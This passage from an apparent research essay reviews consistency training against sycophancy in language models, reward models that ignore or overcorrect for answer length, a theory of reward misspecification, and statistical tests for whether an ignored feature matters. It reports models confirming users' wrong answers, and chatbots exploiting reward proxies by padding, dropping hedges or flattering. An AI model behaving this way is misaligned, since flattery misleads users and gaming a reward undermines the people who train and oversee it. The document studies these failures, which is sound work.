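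These ratios overstate the difference somewhat, because models followed correct cues more often to begin with, so that rate had further to fall. Relative to the starting rates, the drop for correct cues was 0.84 to 1.06 times the drop for wrong ones, except for Llama with BCT. By either measure, the methods did not come close to reducing only the influence of wrong cues.

### Why the correct cues went too

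All four methods train the model to match its own response to the clean prompt. Write $p_0$ for the original model, $p_\theta$ for the trained one, $q$ for a question and $c$ for a cue. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the BCT loss is smallest when

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, c) = p_0(a \mid q).$$

The cue does not appear on the right-hand side, so the best model by this measure is one whose answers don't depend on the cue. The other methods have the same solution, because a model that ignores the cue has the same activations on the text after it, attends to the question in the same way, and gives the cued letter equally often whether or not the cue is present.

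BCT trains a model to keep its own answer even when the user's cue is correct. In the training data, 239 of the 1,213 cues named the correct answer. For 144 of these questions, Gemma's own answer was different, so BCT trained it to give a wrong answer. For Llama there were 114 such questions.

The users' cues in the data were also right only about 20% of the time, while random choices among four options would be right 25% of the time. By the Bayesian rule, ignoring the cues was close to the best policy for those questions. The invariance becomes a mistake when users' cues are more reliable.

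An obvious remedy is to train on targets that depend on whether the cue is right. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions of this with BCT. The first drew its targets from the Bayesian formula, assuming users were right 80% of the time. The second used the correct labels. It kept the model's own answer if that was right, replaced a wrong answer with the correct one if the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions.

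Neither the Bayesian version nor the version with labels made the model selectively ignore wrong cues. On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced the influence of correct cues by 38 points and of wrong cues by 30. The reductions were 28 and 19 points with the Bayesian version, and 24 and 23 with the version with labels. Both versions preserved more of the correct cues' influence, but only because they weakened the training as a whole. On Llama, neither clearly reduced the influence of wrong cues.

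The likely reason is that a better training target for one question does not help the model recognise a correct cue in the next. Correct and incorrect cues differ by a single letter, so the model would have to learn a general habit of checking cues against what it knows. Fine-tuning on at most 1,213 questions apparently did not teach this.

Using a model's own answers as targets can also make it more sycophantic if it already tends that way, as Africa and Mani (2026) showed in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They first made open models sycophantic by training them on problems where the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. ACT then raised the rate at which the models confirmed wrong answers by 19 points on average, and BCT raised it by 10, though the BCT result was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and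 colleagues' results to their own starting models, which often gave sycophantic answers even to the clean prompts. When they compared versions of Llama, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in base models but hardly changed it in models that had already had ordinary instruction training, as most deployed chatbots have.

### Cues in other places

The protection also depended on where the cue appeared. Gupta and colleagues had trained with every cue before the question. They then placed cues at the start of the prompt, just before the answer options, just after them, or at the end. The table shows how much of the wrong cues' influence each method removed.

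| Model and method | Start (%) | Before options | After options | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

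A negative number means wrong cues had more influence than before training. Cues after the options were stronger to begin with, but the gap remained when the researchers compared cues of similar strength. Only RMCT on Llama worked well in every position. RMCT's figures for the later positions on Gemma are misleading, because that model had come to answer D about half the time whatever the question, which made it seem to resist cues for other letters. A stricter count lowered its figures to 18% after the options and 10% at the end.

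Varying the position of the cues during training helped. BCT with cues in all four places removed 93% of the influence of wrong cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama, but protection at the start fell by about half on Llama. The loss on correct cues was still 1.25 and 1.42 times the loss on wrong ones. An overseer who tested only wrong cues at the start of the prompt would have missed both problems.

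Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Language models move information between parts of a text through components called *attention heads*, and earlier research had identified a few that carry a cue to the answer. If training had removed this route, the remaining errors should have come from somewhere else. To test this, the researchers replaced those heads' activations with their values from the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did in the untrained models, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12%. Training therefore seems to have weakened the signal without removing the route.

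For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in layers before the heads that carry the cue. Gautam and colleagues had found that BCT changes a model along a different internal direction from the other methods they tested. Even so, BCT was no more selective than the rest.

These results come from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason before answering, and reasoning first might let a model check the cue. Only 14 of the 27 predictions held, including that every method would reduce the influence of correct cues in every training run and that the same heads would still carry the remaining errors. The failed predictions were mostly about which method would generalise best and how large certain effects would be. The researchers had not planned the comparisons of correct and wrong cues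 in the form given here. The central finding is probably reliable, since it follows from the objectives and appeared in both models, but the exact ratios may not hold for other models.

### When the user has a reason

Ignoring a correct hint may not be a fault if the hint comes without evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because an unsupported claim can happen to be true and good evidence can support a wrong answer. By that standard, a model that can't tell correct hints from incorrect ones should give them equal weight. The more serious worry is that a model trained to resist users will also resist good reasons.

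Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They first had a model answer a question. If the answer was right, they proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the answer was wrong, they sent a note with relevant evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

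They trained four small models to resist the first kind of message using *preference optimisation*, which makes one response more probable relative to another. Three of the models gave in less often on all four datasets, but in nine of those twelve cases they also became worse at correcting themselves on at least one of two measures. The largest loss was on a fact-checking task, where Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 points less often but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when it received evidence. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the same model improved in both respects when answering questions about little-known people and things.

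Before any extra training, the models were somewhat biased against evidence from users. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion lowered the average correction rate in all four models, by 7 to 15 points.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in more recent models. They measured how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the suggestions corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so by the usual measure it was much less sycophantic. But it adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus may just be less likely to change its answers, so a comparison between two models can't show what caused this.

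Their experiments within a single model are more informative. Instructions that warned a model only about deferring to the user also made it less responsive to reliable sources, and the two effects rose and fell together. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

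None of these experiments used consistency training, but they suggest that deferring to users and learning from evidence rely on some of the same mechanisms. Any method that suppresses deference may therefore also damage the model's ability to learn from evidence.

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, came closer to testing consistency training in larger models, using two 32-billion-parameter models that reason before answering. In many of their prompts, a *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model) gave the model the goal of agreeing with the user, who then stated a false belief. One of their training methods, like BCT, uses the model's own response without the pressure as the target.

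Training models to ignore users' hints removed almost all the false answers. But the models also stopped following harmless instructions in the system prompt, keeping secrets they had been asked to keep, and mentioning the pressure in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna call this *context blindness*. Gupta and colleagues add that, in the same study, models trained this way agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer. Using larger models or having them write out their reasoning evidently did not prevent the problem.

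### Political topics

Developers may also want a model to treat political sides alike. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply consistency training to political manipulation in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Whether treating sides alike means that the overseer judges the political side irrelevant depends on what the overseer wants to keep the same.

If two users ask for help with speeches for candidates from rival parties, a developer can reasonably require equal effort and an equally respectful tone, since the party is irrelevant to both. But if the users ask how much each party's tax plan would add to the deficit, and one plan would add twice as much as the other, a model that has to give matching answers will be wrong about at least one of them. Training on pairs of prompts is safe here only if someone has checked, for each pair, that the right answer is the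 same. The user's own politics should not change a factual answer, but it may matter if the user wants arguments that would persuade people like them.

### Training that keeps correct cues

The most promising remedies reward something other than agreement with the clean answer. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with cues that name the correct answer half the time. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model is rewarded for a correct answer whether the cue is right or wrong, and the trained models maintained their performance when the cue was right.

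This removes the main flaw in the objective, because a model no longer gets the best score by repeating a wrong answer after a correct cue. However, keeping performance under correct cues doesn't show that the model is selective about which cues it ignores, since a model that ignored all cues would also keep the accuracy it had without them. A stricter test would count how often a correct cue helps on questions the model gets wrong by itself.

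In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025) train models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study found that a model trained only to resist persuasion gets worse at accepting useful persuasion, and that preference optimisation can teach a model when to accept it. Training for both therefore preserved some willingness to change a wrong answer.

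The training method may matter as much as the examples. According to Gupta and colleagues, Yang and Yeung's *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) compared preference optimisation with ordinary supervised training on the same targets, and on its benchmark only preference optimisation taught the model when to accept a correction. This fits the failure of the label-based version of BCT, which was also supervised. Preference optimisation may work better because it shows the model both a good and a bad response to the same message, so the model has to learn what separates them.

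Preference optimisation does not always work, though. Ma and colleagues used it to train their four models on both goals at once, resisting pressure and accepting evidence, but the two did not improve together in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which gave in to pressure least often before training, did worst, failing on three of the four datasets.

Tang and Khanna's remedy, PACT, makes two changes to their BCT-like training. The target still contains the model's own honest reasoning and answer, but it now begins with a short passage in which the model acknowledges the pressure and resolves to answer on the merits. The training data also include ordinary tasks in which the model should follow the system prompt. PACT reduced false answers from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%. The models still followed harmless instructions, kept secrets and mentioned the pressure in their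 reasoning about as reliably as before training.

PACT therefore preserves attention to the context, which is useful, for example, to someone who reads the model's reasoning to check on it. But its target answer is still the one the model gave without the pressure, and its examples of sycophancy include only users who were wrong about something the model knew. None of those examples rewards a model for accepting a correct suggestion about something it doesn't know.

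## What happens when the reward cannot see a feature?

A chatbot trained to ignore users' hints fails to respond to them, but it doesn't change them. When a *reward model* ignores a feature of an answer, that feature can change, because the model trained on its scores learns to produce whatever scores highest. The trained model isn't penalized for changing the feature itself, and training will push it to do so whenever the change improves something that does affect the score.

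Suppose a system divides 10 units of a resource between $x$ and $y$, and the true value of the result is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. An even split gives the best possible value, $2\sqrt5 \approx 4.47$. If the reward depends only on $x$ and increases with it, the system puts all 10 units there and the true value falls to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The system reduces $y$ to zero, even though nobody asked it to, because those units could go to $x$.

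Optimising this reward can help at first. If the system starts with $x = 1$ and $y = 9$, the true value is 4, and it rises to 4.47 as the first four units move from $y$ to $x$. Every unit moved after that lowers it. A developer who checked the system early would think the reward was working.

### How bad it can get

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general case. A state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute, keeps them from all increasing without limit. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The reward covers only some of the $L$ attributes and rises with each one it covers.

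Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its floor. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. They point out that this isn't surprising and may not be harmful. In the example, the floor of $y$ is 0, so the true value can't fall below 3.16 once all 10 units are in $x$.

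The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. It concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$:

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\}.$$

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$, then optimising any incomplete reward eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Loosely, compactness means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The set is compact if, for example, utility and the constraint are both sums over the attributes, the utility each attribute adds per unit of resource shrinks toward zero, and the resources needed to increase it never become negligible.

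A variant of the example meets these conditions. Let the true value be $(1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y})$, and let $y$ go below zero, as a bank balance can. An even split is worth 1.99. Optimising $x$ alone gives a value of 1.00 if the floor of $y$ is 0, −18 if it is −3, and −146 if it is −5.

The theorem assumes that the reward never changes and that optimisation runs to the end. Language model training usually stops well before that, and includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. I would therefore read the theorem as describing which way training pushes a model, not as predicting where the model will end up.

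Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. First, the system can hold the omitted attributes at their current values, so any gain in reward is a real gain. But this requires protecting things the developer failed to list. Second, the developer can keep updating the reward to cover whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates.

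### Why developers discount length

Answer length is the best-documented case in language models. People often prefer longer answers, partly because a detailed answer needs more words. A chatbot trained with a reward model that has learned this preference will pad its answers.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat length as non-causal, arguing that changing only the length of a maths solution can change its score even when the solution is no better or worse. Their reward model, CausalRM, splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. Training makes a second predictor fail to recover people's preferences from the other part, and nobody has to specify which features are spurious.

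CausalRM's scores for maths solutions barely vary with length. When the researchers grouped the preferred solutions by length, its average scores for the groups had a standard deviation of 0.03, while other reward models clearly scored longer solutions lower. CausalRM also predicted preferences better than the best alternative, by 1.8 points on familiar maths problems and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones.

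Length doesn't fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model exactly, because people don't always want longer answers. But they do value explanations, caveats and worked steps, which add length. A correct maths solution stays correct at any length, so maths is a favourable place to test length neutrality.

### When people wanted the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (*Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, 2025) tested two debiasing methods on people's comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The first balanced the training data so that preferred answers were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by similar amounts. The second, Odin, gave the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, then discarded the length output. The table also includes the researchers' own adaptive method.

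| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors where people preferred the shorter answer | Errors where people preferred the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing and Odin reduced the correlation between reward and length, as intended. But they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs where people preferred the longer answer.

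Some of those extra errors are not damage. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, saw a similar drop with their own method and argue that it doesn't show worse judgment, because a reward model that ranked answers purely by length would make no errors on these pairs. This is a good objection to reading the last column by itself, but it is less convincing against the table as a whole, since the adaptive method removed the overall correlation just as thoroughly and was still the most accurate of the four.

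The adaptive method scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y),$$

where $q$ is a quality score trained not to correlate with length, $\ell$ is a length score, and the weight $w$ depends only on the prompt. Length can then count for more after "Explain to me like I'm five" than after a narrow question about what makes garlic spicy.

Bu and colleagues then trained chatbots on each reward and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward. Lengths are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

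| Reward used in training | Average length | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 198 | 16% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| Odin | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 28% |

The chatbot trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model, so it had removed more than the padding. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so they may have exaggerated its losses. This bias can't explain the adaptive method's wins, because its answers were shorter than the ones they beat.

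The adaptive method was more accurate than the other two debiasing methods on two further datasets and with two further base models. But an ordinary reward model was slightly more accurate than all three debiasing methods in three of those four comparisons.

### Reward models that penalise correct answers for being long

By 2026 some widely used reward models had the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of many school maths problems. They then had a language model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original or the longer version.

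None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested passed. An older one, based on DeBERTa, chose short correct solutions at chance and long correct ones much more often. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and scored some wrong solutions above correct but wordy ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues blame the overcorrection on this. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the curation, but the explanation is plausible.

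People may reasonably score a 477-word solution to a school maths problem below the 171-word version because they dislike its length, but that is hardly a reason to score it below a wrong answer.

One of the newer models penalised length among correct maths solutions, but an overall correlation would not have revealed this, because the model's scores rose with length on a general set of answers (a correlation of 0.27).

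To correct the bias, the researchers removed the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separates long correct solutions from short correct ones. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm.

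### Suppressing one feature moves the pressure to another

Khani and Liang found that a classifier that couldn't use one spurious feature relied more on another. A reward has the same weakness, but the model trained on it can also produce more of the other feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this by training a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a reward model's scores minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each penalty.

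| | No charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

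A model under pressure to be brief will probably drop hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" first, because they take up tokens and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. But I doubt that this explains the whole 15-point loss on TriviaQA, because a small model may also answer worse when it has less room to work towards the answer. The reward model in this experiment also already penalised wordy correct solutions, so the length penalty added to an existing overcorrection.

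Brevity could also increase flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

A debiasing method can look successful on a fixed set of answers and still fail in use. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) introduced a method that estimates how much of a score comes from length and subtracts it, and reported better length-controlled win rates, especially for strongly biased reward models. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled. But among answers to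 the *same* prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them by more than their original bias. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers raised the win rate for two reward models and lowered it for two others.

In an invented example, two essays of 400 and 600 words answer one prompt and both score 8, while two factual answers of 40 and 60 words answer another and both score 4. Score and length are strongly correlated across the four, although length makes no difference within either pair. A straight-line correction for length, fitted to all four, would subtract about 1.6 points more from the longer essay than from the shorter one. Since a reward model's job is to compare answers to the same prompt, the correction would create a bias where there was none.

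Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction succeeded, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true reward. In their proof, the reward, the correction and the test answers stay the same, and changing only the model at the start of training can produce any of these outcomes. None of the 30 published works on debiasing they surveyed reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

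### Results in which quality held up

In other experiments, debiasing kept or improved quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presented DIR, which penalises a reward model if its internal representation of two answers reveals which is longer. A chatbot trained on the resulting reward averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 63.3% for a chatbot trained on a popular reward model without DIR. TriviaQA accounts for about three quarters of the gain over the baseline. The chatbot's answers to open-ended prompts were also shorter than the baseline's (679 tokens against 754), and a language-model judge preferred them 54.3% of the time.

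DIR removed much less of the length effect than the methods that did badly, lowering the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. In the same study, a flat penalty per token lowered the benchmark average to 61.4%, with losses of 7 to 8 points on MMLU and school maths. A flat penalty thus reduced accuracy in both studies, but on different tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that scores rise steeply with length among short answers and then level off, so a flat penalty is probably too large for long answers.

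Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. They tested an unconditional version and a conditional one, which treated preferred and rejected answers separately. Chatbots trained with either version won more comparisons than those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty, but this is a weak baseline because length penalties performed poorly elsewhere.

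Results for formatting are similarly mixed. Li and colleagues planted false preferences for bold text and lists in their training data. An ordinary reward model trained on this data chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.0% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51.2% and improved accuracy on three of the four parts of a standard test. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found that every correct maths answer in that test had its result in a box, while every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

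Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It lost 2 to 6 points on the original test but gained 3 to 4 on altered versions of the chat and reasoning questions. Chatbots that used it won up to 59% of comparisons. On safety questions it did worse on both versions. Perhaps training on paraphrases had taught it to ignore information in the wording of those answers.

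### What separates the good results from the bad

Much depends on whether a method aims for no correlation with length at all, or only among answers of equal quality. Let $q$ be an answer's quality and $\ell$ its length, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. If better answers tend to be longer, $\rho$ is positive, and a perfect reward $r = q$ will correlate with length even though it pays nothing for length itself. To remove that correlation by subtracting length, a developer has to use

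$$r = q - \rho\,\ell, \qquad \text{since}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(q - \rho\,\ell,\ \ell) = \rho - \rho = 0.$$

The longer of two equally good answers now gets the lower score. Fein and colleagues measured this overcorrection, and their remedy avoids it by comparing only correct solutions with each other. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) similarly trains reward models on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar length but different content. It reports less length bias and more concise answers.

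Conditioning doesn't guarantee a good result. Wang and colleagues also tested their two penalties on reviews, where the feature to ignore was a topic such as music or shoe size. The table shows average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Shoes (Amazon) | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

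People's preferences are also only a stand-in for an answer's quality. If they chose some answers for their length, conditioning on their choices brings the length bias back.

The tasks also differ. The evidence that CausalRM is neutral to length comes from maths tasks, and most of DIR's benchmarks have answers that are right or wrong at any length. Bu and colleagues used open-ended questions, where a fuller explanation can be the better answer. DIR also improved on open-ended prompts, but that result is an average and could hide losses on prompts that need long answers. Bu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both looked separately at pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and found that debiasing made the reward model worse on them.

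## How can one find out that an ignored feature mattered?

Checking whether an ignored feature mattered requires evidence that does not depend on the original judgment that it was irrelevant. Researchers compared debiased reward models with people's own choices, which did not depend on the decision to discount length, and could see that the models misjudged some long answers. The evidence could also be a later outcome, like the patients' reports of knee pain, or fresh labels from people who were not told what to ignore, though they may share the overseer's belief anyway. One can also change the feature in an experiment and observe what happens.

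### Do the labels depend on the feature?

An overseer with independent labels can look for conflicts before training a model. The simplest way is to group records that are identical except for the suspected feature, then count the labels in each group that differ from the group's most common label. This estimates the total dissent that Wang and colleagues defined, and therefore the lowest error that a model ignoring the feature could reach. For the 1,000 invented prescriptions, the count would be 60.

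Real records rarely match so exactly. If every record is unique, every set has one member and the count is zero, however much the feature matters. The overseer can group similar records, but then their labels may also disagree because of the remaining differences between the records, or because some labels are wrong.

Comparing pairs of similar patients avoids part of this problem. Suppose 5% of the recorded doses are wrong at random. Two similar patients with the same kidney function would have different recorded doses 9.5% of the time, and two with different kidney function about 34% of the time. If kidney function didn't affect the correct dose, both figures would be 9.5%.

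A more formal check is the *conditional randomisation test*, which Candès, Fan and colleagues proposed in *Panning for Gold* (2016). It tests whether the label depends on a feature once all the other features are known. For kidney function, it would work like this:

1. Fit a model that predicts the dose from the whole record, and calculate a score $T$ for how much kidney function contributes.
2. Replace each patient's kidney entry with a random one, using the probability that a patient with the same other features has poor kidneys.
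3. Fit the model again and calculate the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ scores from made-up entries, $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(K)}$.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T^{(k)} \ge T\}}{K+1}.$$

If kidney function adds nothing, the real entries are no more useful than the made-up ones, and $T$ is unlikely to stand out. If $K$ is 999 and the real score beats all the others, $p$ is 0.001.

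The test works with any kind of model, but the overseer has to know how the feature is distributed given the other features. A large set of unlabelled records, which a hospital may well have, can help with this. Ordinary regression doesn't require this knowledge, but it can mislead when there are many features. In a simulation with 500 cases and 200 features, Candès and colleagues found that standard p-values wrongly flagged an irrelevant feature 17% to 19% of the time, at a threshold meant to allow 5%.

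Refitting the model hundreds of times for each feature takes a lot of computation. *Knockoffs*, a method from the same paper, takes less. It adds an artificial copy of every feature and fits the model once to see which features contribute clearly more than their copies. On genetic data about Crohn's disease, it found twice as many relevant features as the original analysis.

Both methods can miss a feature that other columns duplicate. If a record contains both kidney function and a blood test that exactly reveals it, each column will look uninformative when tested alone, and an overseer who deletes both will lose the information. Features therefore need to be tested together as well as one at a time.

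Sometimes nobody recorded the feature, but people who make decisions in person may still have noticed it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) tests whether experts' judgments help to predict the outcome among cases with the same recorded inputs. Its main example is emergency doctors' decisions to admit patients. If the experts' judgments do help, the experts are using information that no algorithm could get from those inputs. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, where a positive result is harder to interpret because an adviser's action may change how a student does. Neither test can identify what the experts noticed, but a positive result gives the overseer a reason to ask them.

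### A test that needs no labels

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, describe a test that uses only the inputs. It was designed for features like orientation, which a program can change at will:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Turn every item in one half by a random amount, and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an item came from.
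4. Measure its accuracy on new items prepared in the same way.

If items are equally common in every orientation, turning them changes nothing overall, so the network can only guess and scores about 50%. A higher score means some orientations are more common than others in the data.

On handwritten digits and quarter turns, the network scored 86.9%. The highest possible score is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are zero degrees and leave the digit upright. The network scored 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on QM9, a collection of 133,000 small molecules. The molecules probably line up because of the software that generated them rather than their chemistry. In a dataset of crystals written as text for a language model, a similar network detected shuffled atoms with 95% accuracy.

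The test can detect a pattern in the inputs even if that pattern doesn't affect the labels. Suppose an overseer applied it to kidney function by setting the entry with a coin toss in half the records. If 20% of patients have poor kidneys, the best strategy is to guess "altered" for every record with poor kidneys and "unaltered" for the rest, which is right 65% of the time. The score would be 65% whether or not kidney function affected the dose. If half of all patients had poor kidneys and this was unrelated to their other features, the score would fall to 50%, even though ignoring kidney function would cause more errors than when 20% had poor kidneys.

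Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a score that does use labels. An untrained network assigns each item an orientation, and a second model predicts the label from that orientation alone. They compare how well it predicts with the original orientations and with random ones. On ModelNet40, the second model identified the correct category out of 40 12.5% of the time with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones, a ratio of 1.41. For three properties of the QM9 molecules, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05, so orientation was almost useless for predicting them. Training on randomly rotated copies reduced accuracy on ModelNet40, but for nearly all the QM9 properties it either helped or did no significant harm.

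Low scores on both tests are reassuring about accuracy on similar data. A high score on the first test alone is a reason to investigate, but not to abandon the invariance.

### Learning how much to ignore

Instead of deciding in advance how far a model should ignore a feature, a developer can let training decide. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this called Augerino. For rotation, it turns each training image by a random angle between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ and adjusts $\theta$ along with the model, by minimising

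$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim U[-\theta,\theta]}\; \ell\big(f(R_\phi x),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\theta^2 .$$

Here $R_\phi x$ is the image rotated by $\phi$, and $\ell$ is the usual loss. The second term encourages a wider range. As long as rotation does not change the right answer, widening the range leaves the loss flat, so even a small $\lambda$ pushes $\theta$ up. Once some 6s start to look like 9s, the loss rises steeply and $\theta$ stops growing.

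Benton and colleagues tested Augerino on pictures of two video-game characters, each tilted by up to 45 degrees from either upright or upside down. The label recorded both the character and whether it was upside down. Augerino learned a rotation range of about 45 degrees each way, whether its starting range was too wide or too narrow. When the label was the angle of a face, so that any rotation would make the label wrong, the range shrank almost to zero.

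The method was much less reliable on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs. Bouchacourt and colleagues used it there to learn how far to shift images sideways and up or down. The choice of $\lambda$ largely determined the range it learned, although Benton and colleagues had found that this choice hardly mattered. For some values of $\lambda$, the range grew until it hit the limit that the researchers had set. The best setting raised accuracy from 63.5% to 67.2%. Learning changes of scale as well as shifts gave worse results than learning shifts alone, even though the method could have left the scale unchanged.

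*Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) reports a similar sensitivity in a related method. The method found the correct angle for the video-game characters when it used its own reward for wider ranges, but not when it used Augerino's.

Augerino also uses one range of transformations for every input, as *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) points out. No single range of rotations suits both a 6 and an 8, because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 while an 8 stays an 8. If the feature matters only rarely, a wide range will raise the average loss very little, and the reward for widening the range may outweigh that increase.

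The method's most basic limit is that it depends on the labels being correct. If annotators followed a rule to ignore the feature, the loss will stay flat across the whole range, and Augerino will learn the invariance the overseer wanted to check.

### Comparing errors across the ignored feature

Once a model is in use, its overseer can compare its answers with what happened later. Suppose a hospital has logged 400 of the invented prescriptions and has since established the right dose for each. As before, the model passes the invariance test and is right in 94% of cases. Now split the log by kidney function:

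| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidneys | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Normal kidneys | 320 | 0 | 0% |
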